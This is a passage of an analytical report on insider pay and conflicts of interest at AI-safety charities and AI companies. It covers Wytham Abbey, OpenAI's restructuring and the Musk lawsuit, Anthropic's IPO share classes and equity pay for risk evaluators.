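Donors can check some of this on Form 990, the annual return that most US charities file and must make public. It lists what officers, directors and the highest-paid employees earn, and a separate schedule lists certain transactions with insiders. The charity must also state on the form whether independent people approved top executives' pay using comparison data and a written record. But it doesn't have to publish the data, so a donor can learn that a director earns $450,000 but not whether the board compared this with pay at charities or at AI companies.

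Critics of high pay in AI safety complain that almost any salary looks modest next to those at AI companies. A salary of several hundred thousand dollars is far more than most academic or charity researchers earn, and it can make potential supporters lose trust in the group that pays it. Critics also point out that people who earn that much for warning about AI have a financial reason to keep believing in the danger.

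Defenders reply that many of these people could earn as much or more elsewhere. Greed is a poor explanation for the views of someone who turns down $900,000 to earn $450,000. This reply is convincing when the offer exists. A written offer is better evidence than a survey because it shows what another employer was willing to pay that particular person. The reply is much weaker for someone who has never had such an offer and whose skills an AI company may not want, such as an operations manager or a writer. A board that relies on outside offers should ask to see one.

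Even a real offer shows only what another employer would pay, and the charity may not need to match it. A researcher offered $900,000 elsewhere might care enough about the mission to stay for $250,000. If the charity pays $600,000, it spends $350,000 more than it had to, but the researcher receives no excess benefit if the work is worth $900,000. The law sets a maximum based on market value and doesn't require a charity to find out how little its staff would accept. Paying them as little as possible could also drive good people away.

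### Trustees in England and Wales

English law is stricter about trustees, the people who make up a charity's board. They generally can't receive any benefit from the charity unless its governing document, a statute, the Charity Commission or a court allows it. The Charities Act 2011 lets a charity pay a trustee for services such as building work if a written agreement sets a reasonable price, the other trustees are satisfied that the deal is in the charity's best interests, and only a minority of the board receives such payments. This permission doesn't cover employing a trustee, and chief executives usually stay off the board. The trustees then use their own judgment to set the chief executive's salary, so the problem of choosing a comparison arises in England too.

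### What the law leaves alone

Insiders at an AI company can become much richer than any charity executive without coming under these rules. The excess benefit tax covers charities and the entities they control, so shares can count as a benefit from a charity if the charity controls the company, but not if no charity does, as with Anthropic. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that nonprofit status is a believable promise only if founders can't convert the organization into a company after collecting the money. Such conversions happen in the United States, especially among hospitals, though the law restricts what the new company can do with its profits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later restructured in a way that let insiders hold shares.

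The law also mostly ignores comforts that all the staff share. The excess benefit rules exclude many common untaxed perks and properly documented business expenses, so a work retreat may not count. A charity may give its employees reasonable benefits as long as providing them isn't its main purpose. Yet shared comforts may be where a nonprofit's surplus is most likely to go. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argues that weakly governed nonprofits often become like cooperatives run for their workers. Glaeser found significant signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church, though all still performed their basic missions reasonably well. Glaeser thought competition probably kept them doing so, since a hospital that neglects its patients will lose them to another. An AI safety charity competes mainly for grants, from funders who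 often can't tell how good its work is.

Finally, a charity can waste money without overpaying anyone. The Congressional Research Service cites a cancer charity that signed an unfavorable contract with an outside firm. A federal appeals court held that this didn't make the firm an insider, so the ban on inurement didn't apply. A $2,000 coffee table is a simpler case, because the shop is a stranger and charges everyone the same price. Similarly, if a charity buys a building from a stranger at the market price and uses it for its work, no insider has received an excess benefit, even if a much cheaper building would have done. State law requires a charity's directors to act with reasonable care, but courts are reluctant to second-guess an honest purchase.

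## The purchase and sale of Wytham Abbey

The argument over Wytham Abbey has been about judgment, since no rule about insiders prevents a charity from buying a manor house for its meetings. The house is near Oxford, dates from 1480 and has about 27,000 square feet. The charity now called Effective Ventures bought it in April 2022 for a little under £15 million, closed it to events after two years, and sold it in November 2025 for £6 million. Critics called it a castle and cited it as proof that effective altruists were spending charitable money on themselves.

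### Who proposed, funded and approved it

In December 2022, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a member of the charity's board, explained his role in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*, a thread on the movement's online forum. He developed the idea, raised the money and asked the rest of the board to host the project. The board agreed, and the charity bought the house with money the donor had given for that purpose. Cotton-Barratt thought the agreement to host was the only real decision, because by the time of the purchase the charity had an obligation to the donor. He thought the project would probably have found another host if the board had refused.

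Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totaling £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run the venue. The grants were meant to strengthen the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks, including the risk from AI. Cotton-Barratt and his wife committed to cover a small part of the costs themselves, to show they had something at stake.

Claire Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy while sitting on the charity's board. One critic was astonished that the same person could be on both sides of such a large deal when a colleague could have assessed the application. Defenders replied that a funder learns useful things by having someone inside the charity, and that Zabel gained nothing personally. Even if both points are true, Zabel still had a conflict of interest.

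Much of the blame went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which most people knew as the team that runs the movement's conferences and online forum. That team didn't decide to buy the house. It was one of several projects inside a legal entity that had the same name until 2022, when the entity changed its name to Effective Ventures to avoid this confusion. The entity bought the house before the change, so critics who named the Centre as the buyer were legally right, even if they were thinking of the team.

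Secrecy made the confusion worse. When the news spread on Twitter in December 2022, the charity hadn't announced the purchase and Open Philanthropy hadn't yet published the grant. FTX had collapsed a few weeks earlier, and although its money hadn't paid for the house, people wondered whether it had.

### The case for buying a manor

Cotton-Barratt wanted a specialist conference center like Oberwolfach in Germany, where he had attended some of the best workshops of his doctorate. Researchers could concentrate on ideas there because someone else handled the logistics. He hoped a similar place near Oxford would lead to many valuable workshops that wouldn't otherwise happen. He expected its effect on venue costs to fall between a moderate saving and a mild expense.

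Zabel gave similar reasons. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people interested in working on the long-term future, and in-person events had strongly influenced many of them. The groups it funded ran dozens of events a year, suitable venues booked up early, and hiring one often cost $30,000 to $100,000. Because the charity could resell the house, Zabel's team estimated the real cost to be in the low millions of dollars. They accepted that the charity might lose money but thought it unlikely to lose most of what it had paid.

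One commenter who had organized events in Oxford priced a college there at more than £4,500 a day for 30 people, with bedrooms, meals and lecture rooms. Another, replying to the charity's 2024 *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, used a rule of thumb that owning a property costs 5 percent of its value each year, which would be about £750,000 for the Abbey. By a rough calculation from these figures, the house would pay for itself if it replaced 167 days of hired venues a year, or about three days a week. At 100 days a year, which seemed plausible to some people on the forum, it would cost £300,000 a year more than hiring. This is close to the range Cotton-Barratt gave, though it leaves out the cost of staff.

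Cotton-Barratt looked for houses with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford, and visited the three he found for sale, including the Abbey. The other two cost about £6 million and £9 million, but they needed work that would have cost millions more and probably caused years of delay. Each also had only one room that could hold about 40 people, while the Abbey had several. This is a reasonable answer to people who asked why he hadn't bought a cheaper manor, but a weaker one to those who asked why the venue had to be near Oxford, when a plain building in Luton or Milton Keynes would have cost far less. He wanted easy access to Oxford's intellectual communities, which included the charity's own staff.

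Zabel's team also worried that renovation and upkeep would cost more than Cotton-Barratt forecast, that the process was moving too quickly, and that nobody had worked out how many events would suit the house. They were uneasy that he was leading a project he didn't want to manage once it opened. They approved the project anyway. Money was plentiful in late 2021, and Open Philanthropy was experimenting with saying yes by default to proposals that were ready to go and fitted its priorities.

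### Why the charity sold it

Under the grant, the charity would sell the venue if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, and would use the proceeds for its own operations. After FTX collapsed, there was much less money for this kind of work, and Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants.

Max Daniel evaluated the venue for Open Philanthropy and recommended that it stop the funding and that the charity sell the building. Daniel counted the hire costs that the Abbey saved, the events that happened only because of it, and the improvement in other events. The running costs alone, without the money tied up in the building, clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for these benefits, though the venue would have passed comfortably under the old standard.

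The charity decided to sell in March 2024, while the UK regulator was still conducting an inquiry into it. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that he had underestimated staff and maintenance costs, and that the house had hosted fewer excellent events than he had hoped. He still thought keeping the house might have looked wise by the early 2030s.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that the real motive for the sale was public relations. He warned that the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss, and thought the charity should keep hosting events while it looked for a buyer. Daniel replied that publicity had been one of the ten most important considerations but not one of the top three.

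In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), regretted not objecting to the grant, because the house had become "a symbol of EA hypocrisy and self-servingness" and had damaged people who had nothing to do with it. But he didn't regret that some grants made in good times looked worse once money was short. He argued that a funder with no such grants would have been too cautious.

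Habryka was right about the loss. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), the charity first offered the house at the price it had paid, then cut the price substantially on the advice of property valuers. It eventually lowered the asking price to £5.95 million and completed the sale at £6 million on 11 November 2025. It explained that it didn't want to speculate on when the market for country estates would recover.

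Effective Ventures had promised the proceeds to "high-impact charities." In May 2024, it added to its announcement that some of the money would cover its own general costs, explaining, "I consider EV to be a high-impact charity." The grant had always allowed this use, though the explanation sounds self-serving. Zabel had also said in 2022 that the proceeds would replace some of the grants that Open Philanthropy and others would otherwise have made to the charity. If so, the charity gained little by keeping the money.

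### How much the venue lost

If the purchase price was £14.9 million, the charity lost £8.9 million, or 60 percent, on the building. Its accounts record a smaller loss, £8.6 million, because it had already deducted some depreciation. The grants exceeded the purchase price by £2.4 million. If the charity spent all of that on renovation and running costs, the total net cost was £11.3 million. This excludes the sale fees, any further cost of looking after an empty house for 18 months, and whatever £14.9 million could have earned elsewhere.

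If hiring a venue costs £4,500 a day, the Abbey would have had to replace about 2,500 days of venue hire to break even. It was open for about 750 days at most, so it would have fallen short even if it had been full every night. The £4,500 includes meals, which the charity still had to provide at the Abbey, so the true number of days is higher.

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) says the Abbey hosted about 20 workshops and conferences that year. If each lasted four days and the Abbey was equally busy in its first year, it hosted 160 days of events and saved at most £720,000 in venue hire. The assumption about the first year is generous, because the charity was still setting up the venue in December 2022. The net loss is then about £10.6 million, or £265,000 for each of the 40 events.

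Some events may have been worth that much. One organizer used the Abbey to bring AI alignment researchers together with people from another field, and found the meeting valuable for the organizer's own research. But to justify the loss, the average event needed to be worth £265,000 more than what its guests would have done without the Abbey. Daniel, who examined the events in detail, didn't think they justified even the running costs under the new standard.

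The low resale price accounts for most, but not all, of the loss. If the charity had got back everything it paid, the venue would still have needed about 530 days of events to cover the other £2.4 million, more than three times as many as it probably hosted.

Lightcone's experience in California suggests that a venue can be much busier than this. In 2022, it was using a smaller rented house near Berkeley, suitable for retreats of 10 to 15 people, about 75 percent of the time, while the Abbey's 80 days a year would be 22 percent. Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a larger Berkeley venue that charges groups for events. The Abbey was free, so its managers never learned how many groups would have paid. Charging is an imperfect test of demand, since many of these groups get their money from the same few funders, but a group that has to pay has a reason to consider somewhere cheaper.

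### Self-serving reasoning or honest error

People with no part in the purchase also misjudged the resale price. One prediction on the forum in 2022 was that the eventual loss would be between $1 million and $3 million. Other commenters warned that a single manor is a riskier investment than a range of properties, and that an old house is expensive to maintain. The buyers could therefore have known in 2022 that they might lose a lot, though they could not have known that FTX would collapse or that they would be selling within two years.

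Honest error explains this well. Cotton-Barratt put in some of his own money and didn't want to run the venue, which would be odd if he had mainly wanted to enjoy a manor himself. Effective Ventures reports that its trustees received no pay or other benefits in the years ending June 2024 and June 2025. The people who enjoyed the house were mostly guests at its events, including researchers from outside the movement.

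However, the people who proposed, funded and used the Abbey belonged to much the same community, and their arguments about the benefits of its charm were hard to test, as was the high-stakes argument. One supporter, an academic who had been to about 70 conferences, thought that beautiful old venues made people take ideas more seriously, and suspected that a house built in 1480 might encourage them to think in terms of centuries. Another commenter replied that this sounded like motivated reasoning. A third complained that Cotton-Barratt's explanation would have read the same "had the cost been £1.5m or £150m." Cotton-Barratt said he had made cost calculations but didn't publish them in the thread.

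If its reasoning was self-serving, Open Philanthropy would have held this house to a lower standard than a similar request from strangers. It did lower its standard, but for ready-made proposals in general. Zabel explained that Open Philanthropy wanted to give more influence to experienced people who understood its long-run priorities, so the leniency favored people it already trusted. This resembles the naivety in the NGO halo effect more than greed. Zabel's team had identified most of the problems that later made the project fail, but went ahead without resolving them. Nobody can now establish whether they would have insisted on answers if Cotton-Barratt had proposed an ordinary office building in a less appealing town.

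## How OpenAI's founders and staff came to hold shares

OpenAI's insiders own part of the organization, whereas no individual could own a share of Wytham Abbey. In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. OpenAI began as a charity, which could not have given him shares. Its structure changed in several steps, and its leaders gave reasons connected to the mission for each one.

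### A charity that needed computers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI means AI that can match or exceed people across a very wide range of tasks. OpenAI was a nonprofit, so it had no owners. Musk gave it $38 million in its first years. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) still describes the mission as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return."

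Building AI takes a lot of computing power. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) describes a June 2017 email in which Brockman thanked Musk for asking Microsoft's chief executive for access to 10,000 specialized chips, which OpenAI needed just to enter a video game competition. That autumn, the founders discussed how to raise much more money. One idea was a for-profit company that could attract investors and give employees a stake.

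Both reasons were sound. The non-distribution constraint bars a nonprofit from selling investors a share of its future surplus, so it has to find donors willing to give billions. It also can't offer researchers stock, which lets a company pay them partly with money it hopes to earn.

Brockman and another founder, Ilya Sutskever, proposed a division of the shares that, according to Local News Matters, would have given Musk a bare majority and the two of them 11 percent each. The founders never carried out this plan. Altman testified that Musk's attempts to gain more control concerned him because OpenAI was founded partly on the belief that no one person should control AGI. Brockman testified that Musk had wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*. Musk left the board in 2018.

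### Shares with a limit

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors and staff could earn from it. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested that year. OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that restructuring had been necessary to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race.

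Staff now had a stake in the company's success. Brockman agreed in court that he had paid nothing for his stake, which is normal when people receive shares for their work. The nonprofit kept control of the company and a claim on any extraordinary profits. OpenAI also announced that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and that those directors couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules were a safeguard for later decisions, but the founders had already had a conflict of interest, whatever their intentions, when they helped choose a structure that could make them rich.

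In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and most of the staff threatened to leave. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman, or distrusted a board that explained very little. Whatever their reasons, the nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last when the people whose work made the company valuable opposed it.

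### Removing the limit

OpenAI later proposed a bigger change. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the first version would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the proposal, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to.

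OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, turning the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent and a right to more shares if the company's value grows enough. Microsoft got about 27 percent, which left about 47 percent for staff and other investors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), gave three reasons for the change: a simpler structure, the ability to keep advancing AI, and a way for the nonprofit to get major resources before AGI arrives.

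Whether the foundation gained from this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as a simplification, that everyone else's claims under the old limits totaled $1 trillion and were paid first. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old structure, while a 26 percent stake would be worth $208 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the old structure, while its stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. In this example, the old structure is better for the foundation if OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion.

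The other shareholders, including insiders, get less if OpenAI is moderately successful but much more if it is enormously successful. Anyone at OpenAI who expected AGI to transform the economy should therefore have expected shareholders to benefit from removing the limit. The change may still have been good for the mission, since investors might have refused to fund the work on the old terms. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, calls it a major loss for the public but acknowledges that the foundation can now start spending sooner.

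### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024, by which time he owned a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman and award well over $100 billion to charity. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk had sued because he couldn't control it. Its lawyers also said Musk had himself proposed a for-profit company, provided he kept control.

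On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. The court dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely," according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

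The jury answered only the questions about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether the founders had broken a promise to a charity or whether anyone had unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that jurors didn't decide on Microsoft's role or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival.

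Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) describes only a plan to appeal, despite its title. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the deadline depended on a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that any appeal will concern a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that question, he would still have to prove wrongdoing.

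### What Brockman's journal shows

The evidence at the trial included Brockman's private journal. In August 2017, while the founders were discussing the for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same entry, he wondered whether Musk was the leader he would choose and called this the only chance to "get out from Elon." Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman closely about the entry. Brockman said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked if he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he hadn't. He said he had asked Altman how to donate money, and that Altman had promised to get back to him.

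In November 2017, Brockman also wrote in his journal that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed course three months later, "then it was a lie." He expected Musk to say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company, and he thought Musk would be right. Molo presented the journal as evidence that the founders were looking for a way out of a commitment they had made to Musk, but someone trying not to make a false promise might have written much the same thing.

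A private journal is better evidence of what a person was thinking than a public statement, because the writer isn't trying to impress anyone. Brockman's journal shows that he thought about his own wealth while he was helping to choose OpenAI's structure. But Musk's lawyers picked the entries, and people write down plenty of passing thoughts. The journal also doesn't show whether the money changed his decision. We would need to know whether he would have supported a for-profit company that raised just as much from investors but gave him nothing.

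A person can want to be rich and also believe in the mission. In 2017, a for-profit company would have served both of Brockman's aims, so we can't tell from his support for it which mattered more. The situation also made self-serving reasoning easy, because the need for capital gave him a respectable argument for something that would benefit him.

That argument justifies some shares better than others. OpenAI had to sell shares to raise capital, and it had to offer them to researchers who could work elsewhere. The argument is weaker for Brockman's shares, because he already worked there and by his own account a billion dollars would have been enough. When he testified, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. His stake was about 3.5 percent of the company, while a $1 billion stake would have been about 0.1 percent.

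In Brockman's defense, nobody knew in 2019 what the shares would be worth. If they had one chance in 30 of reaching $30 billion and would otherwise be worthless, their expected value was $1 billion. That could justify giving him the shares, but it doesn't show that the mission benefits from his keeping all of them now. Brockman answered that the nonprofit's own stake, worth as much as $200 billion, was an extraordinary success for the mission.

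Musk's motives are also hard to establish. He would have been OpenAI's largest shareholder under the unused 2017 plan, and winning in court would have hurt a competitor. His expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified that the potential profits from AGI could lead companies to put safety second. Russell agreed, when asked, that this would apply to Musk too if his company Tesla was developing AGI.

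### The agreement with California

Musk lost because of a deadline, but California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could still set conditions on the restructuring. In a memorandum signed in October 2025, he agreed not to object if OpenAI kept certain promises (California Attorney General, 2025). He relied on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

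The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock. It alone can appoint directors, it can remove them, and it must approve any sale of the company or change to its mission. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this control is separate from the foundation's 26 percent stake. The foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

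The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide matters of safety and security. A committee of the foundation's board can delay or stop the release of an AI model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. But OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security," and the directors can also weigh profits in other matters.

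The same people also hold most of the seats on the boards of both the foundation and the company. As foundation directors, they have a duty to the charity's mission, but as company directors they must also consider shareholders. If the foundation needed to overrule the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on. The agreement requires annual training on these duties. It also gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the foundation's board.

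OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Christiano also advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, and he will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

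*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, concluded that OpenAI had done the minimum. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards and can outvote the other two. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics said the agreement was full of loopholes as soon as it appeared. One apparent loophole is that most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company easily complies if independence only means not working there. But Not For Private Gain objects that two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. It also found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company.

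OpenAI regards its structure as a strength. Taylor called it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and the OpenAI Foundation credits both attorneys general with improving it. Directors who serve on both boards also know what the company is doing, while part-time outsiders may not.

Taylor also argued that the more the company succeeds, the more money the foundation can give away. This is true, but it gives even the foundation a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. If delaying a new model cut the company's value by $100 billion, the foundation would lose about $26 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. A director with no shares might therefore hesitate to approve the delay, for entirely unselfish reasons.

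### Altman's stakes in other companies

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he owns stakes in companies that do business with it. In May 2026, news organizations cited a court filing that valued these stakes at more than $2 billion. *OpenAI Report Card*, which collects this coverage, counts about nine companies. The largest stake, about $1.7 billion, is in Helion, a fusion energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, also hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

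An executive who owns part of a supplier but none of OpenAI can gain from a deal that is bad for OpenAI. If he owns 2 percent of the supplier and OpenAI overpays it by $100 million, he gains about $2 million and loses nothing. If he also owned 3.5 percent of OpenAI, he would lose about $3.5 million on those shares and have a reason to bargain harder. Owning shares in OpenAI creates other conflicts of interest, but it can reduce conflicts of interest over purchases.

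None of this shows that OpenAI overpaid anyone. In 2024, after an earlier report on Altman's investments, Taylor said that Altman had been open about them and followed the company's policies. Brockman testified that he took part in discussions about the deals with Cerebras and CoreWeave, two suppliers in which he had stakes. He believed he had disclosed his interests to a board member, Shivon Zilis, but offered no proof that he had told Musk. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

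*OpenAI Report Card* calls these transactions "self-dealing." But the legal ban on self-dealing covers only private foundations, and Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity. The important question is whether the terms were fair, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the contracts and knowing who approved them.

### The foundation's first large tax return

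The New York Times obtained the foundation's 2025 return, its first since the restructuring, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The foundation began the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. This total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

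The reported figures are for assets and grants. The form's entries on directors' pay and transactions with insiders are more useful for judging whether insiders benefit, but they might not include a contract between the company and a supplier.

The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, an average of roughly $200,000 each. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the foundation had received its new stake only two months earlier and couldn't spend shares without selling them.

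The OpenAI Foundation's spending in 2026 is a better test. In March, it said it would spend $1 billion during the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by early December the foundation had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. A billion dollars is 0.6 percent of its $167 billion in assets. If it were a private foundation, it would generally have to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. It has no such obligation, and a new charity that tried to give away $8 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. But OpenAI's leaders justified the restructuring partly by the resources it would provide before AGI arrives, and Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI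 by the end of 2026.

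## Anthropic shares, promises to donate, and the groups they may fund

Most of the Anthropic shares meant for charity still belong to the founders and employees, many of whom have promised to give away some of their shares. At OpenAI, a foundation owns the shares meant for charity.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million, and that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. A typical employee probably has much less. If the total includes the seven founders, who own about $19.9 billion each, everyone else averages about $17.5 million.

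Anthropic's founders have all promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, about $111 billion at the offer price. Pollard reports that the company has also pledged 5 percent of its own shares, worth about $75 billion. The two pledges together exceed the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. But the founders may be able to change their minds. One member of effective altruism's online forum knew of no legal mechanism that binds them, and thought that people who promise to give away fortunes seldom do. Some employees, by contrast, have signed binding pledges.

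### Who controls the votes

Shares in most companies carry both a claim on profits and a vote, but Anthropic has largely separated the two. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares, describes the rights of each class.

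| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company that the seven founders set up | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

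Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that the single Class F share prevents anyone from outvoting the founders by buying ordinary shares. The founders own about 9 percent of the company's value. If they gave away 80 percent of their shares, they would own less than 2 percent and still have 50.1 percent of the general votes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the people leading AI's economic boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away their wealth but have so far kept most of their power.

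The Class F share separates votes from money, so a founder can donate without losing influence. This removes one reason for keeping the money. That reason came up when Holden Karnofsky announced his departure from Open Philanthropy in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, and a reader asked whether he was doing anything about his financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky replied that his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, didn't plan to sell all her shares, that it was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

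A founder who has donated most of their shares also loses relatively little if they make a decision that hurts the company. Investors normally dislike it when people with such a small stake control a business, but this could be a safeguard at a company that may one day have to withdraw a dangerous product.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders. Its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic shares directly, so they would not lose money on shares of their own if the company put safety ahead of sales. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If so, the people who would lose the most money from a safety decision can overrule trustees who were chosen for having no such stake. They would have to agree with each other first, though, and many of them joined Anthropic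 because they cared about safety.

Outsiders can't check exactly how this works, because the trust's agreement isn't public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post from shortly before the offering, lists the three directors the trust had chosen by then: Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who has run the drug company Novartis. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had studied an earlier version of the company's charter, also worried less about the trust's formal powers than about its expertise in AI safety.

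### What a safety decision can cost an employee

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff find signs that a new model is dangerous, and holding it back would cut the share price by 10 percent. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose $4.4 million. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers. The loss would therefore exceed ten years of base salary.

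Employees can reduce this risk by selling, but only slowly. They could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone who started with $44 million in shares and sold as soon as the rules allowed would still own about $24 million worth at the offer price.

In *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 post about AI companies in general, Adam Scholl called paying risk evaluators in equity an "extreme conflict of interest." Scholl wrote that roughly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm about a model could lose a huge sum by doing so, and proposed that companies pay these people in cash instead.

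One commenter calculated that replacing the shares of 1,000 mid-level staff with cash would cost a company about $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. If 50 people do, replacing their shares would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic could afford either amount, since Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion.

A better objection is that shares make a warning more believable. When an evaluator with $40 million in shares says a model is too dangerous to release, colleagues can see that the evaluator will lose money too. They might dismiss the same warning from someone paid only in cash as the view of an outsider with nothing to lose. Someone replied that a company's response to danger shouldn't depend on what the warning cost the person who gave it. The commenter who raised the objection agreed but didn't expect companies to behave that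 well, and still favored cash.

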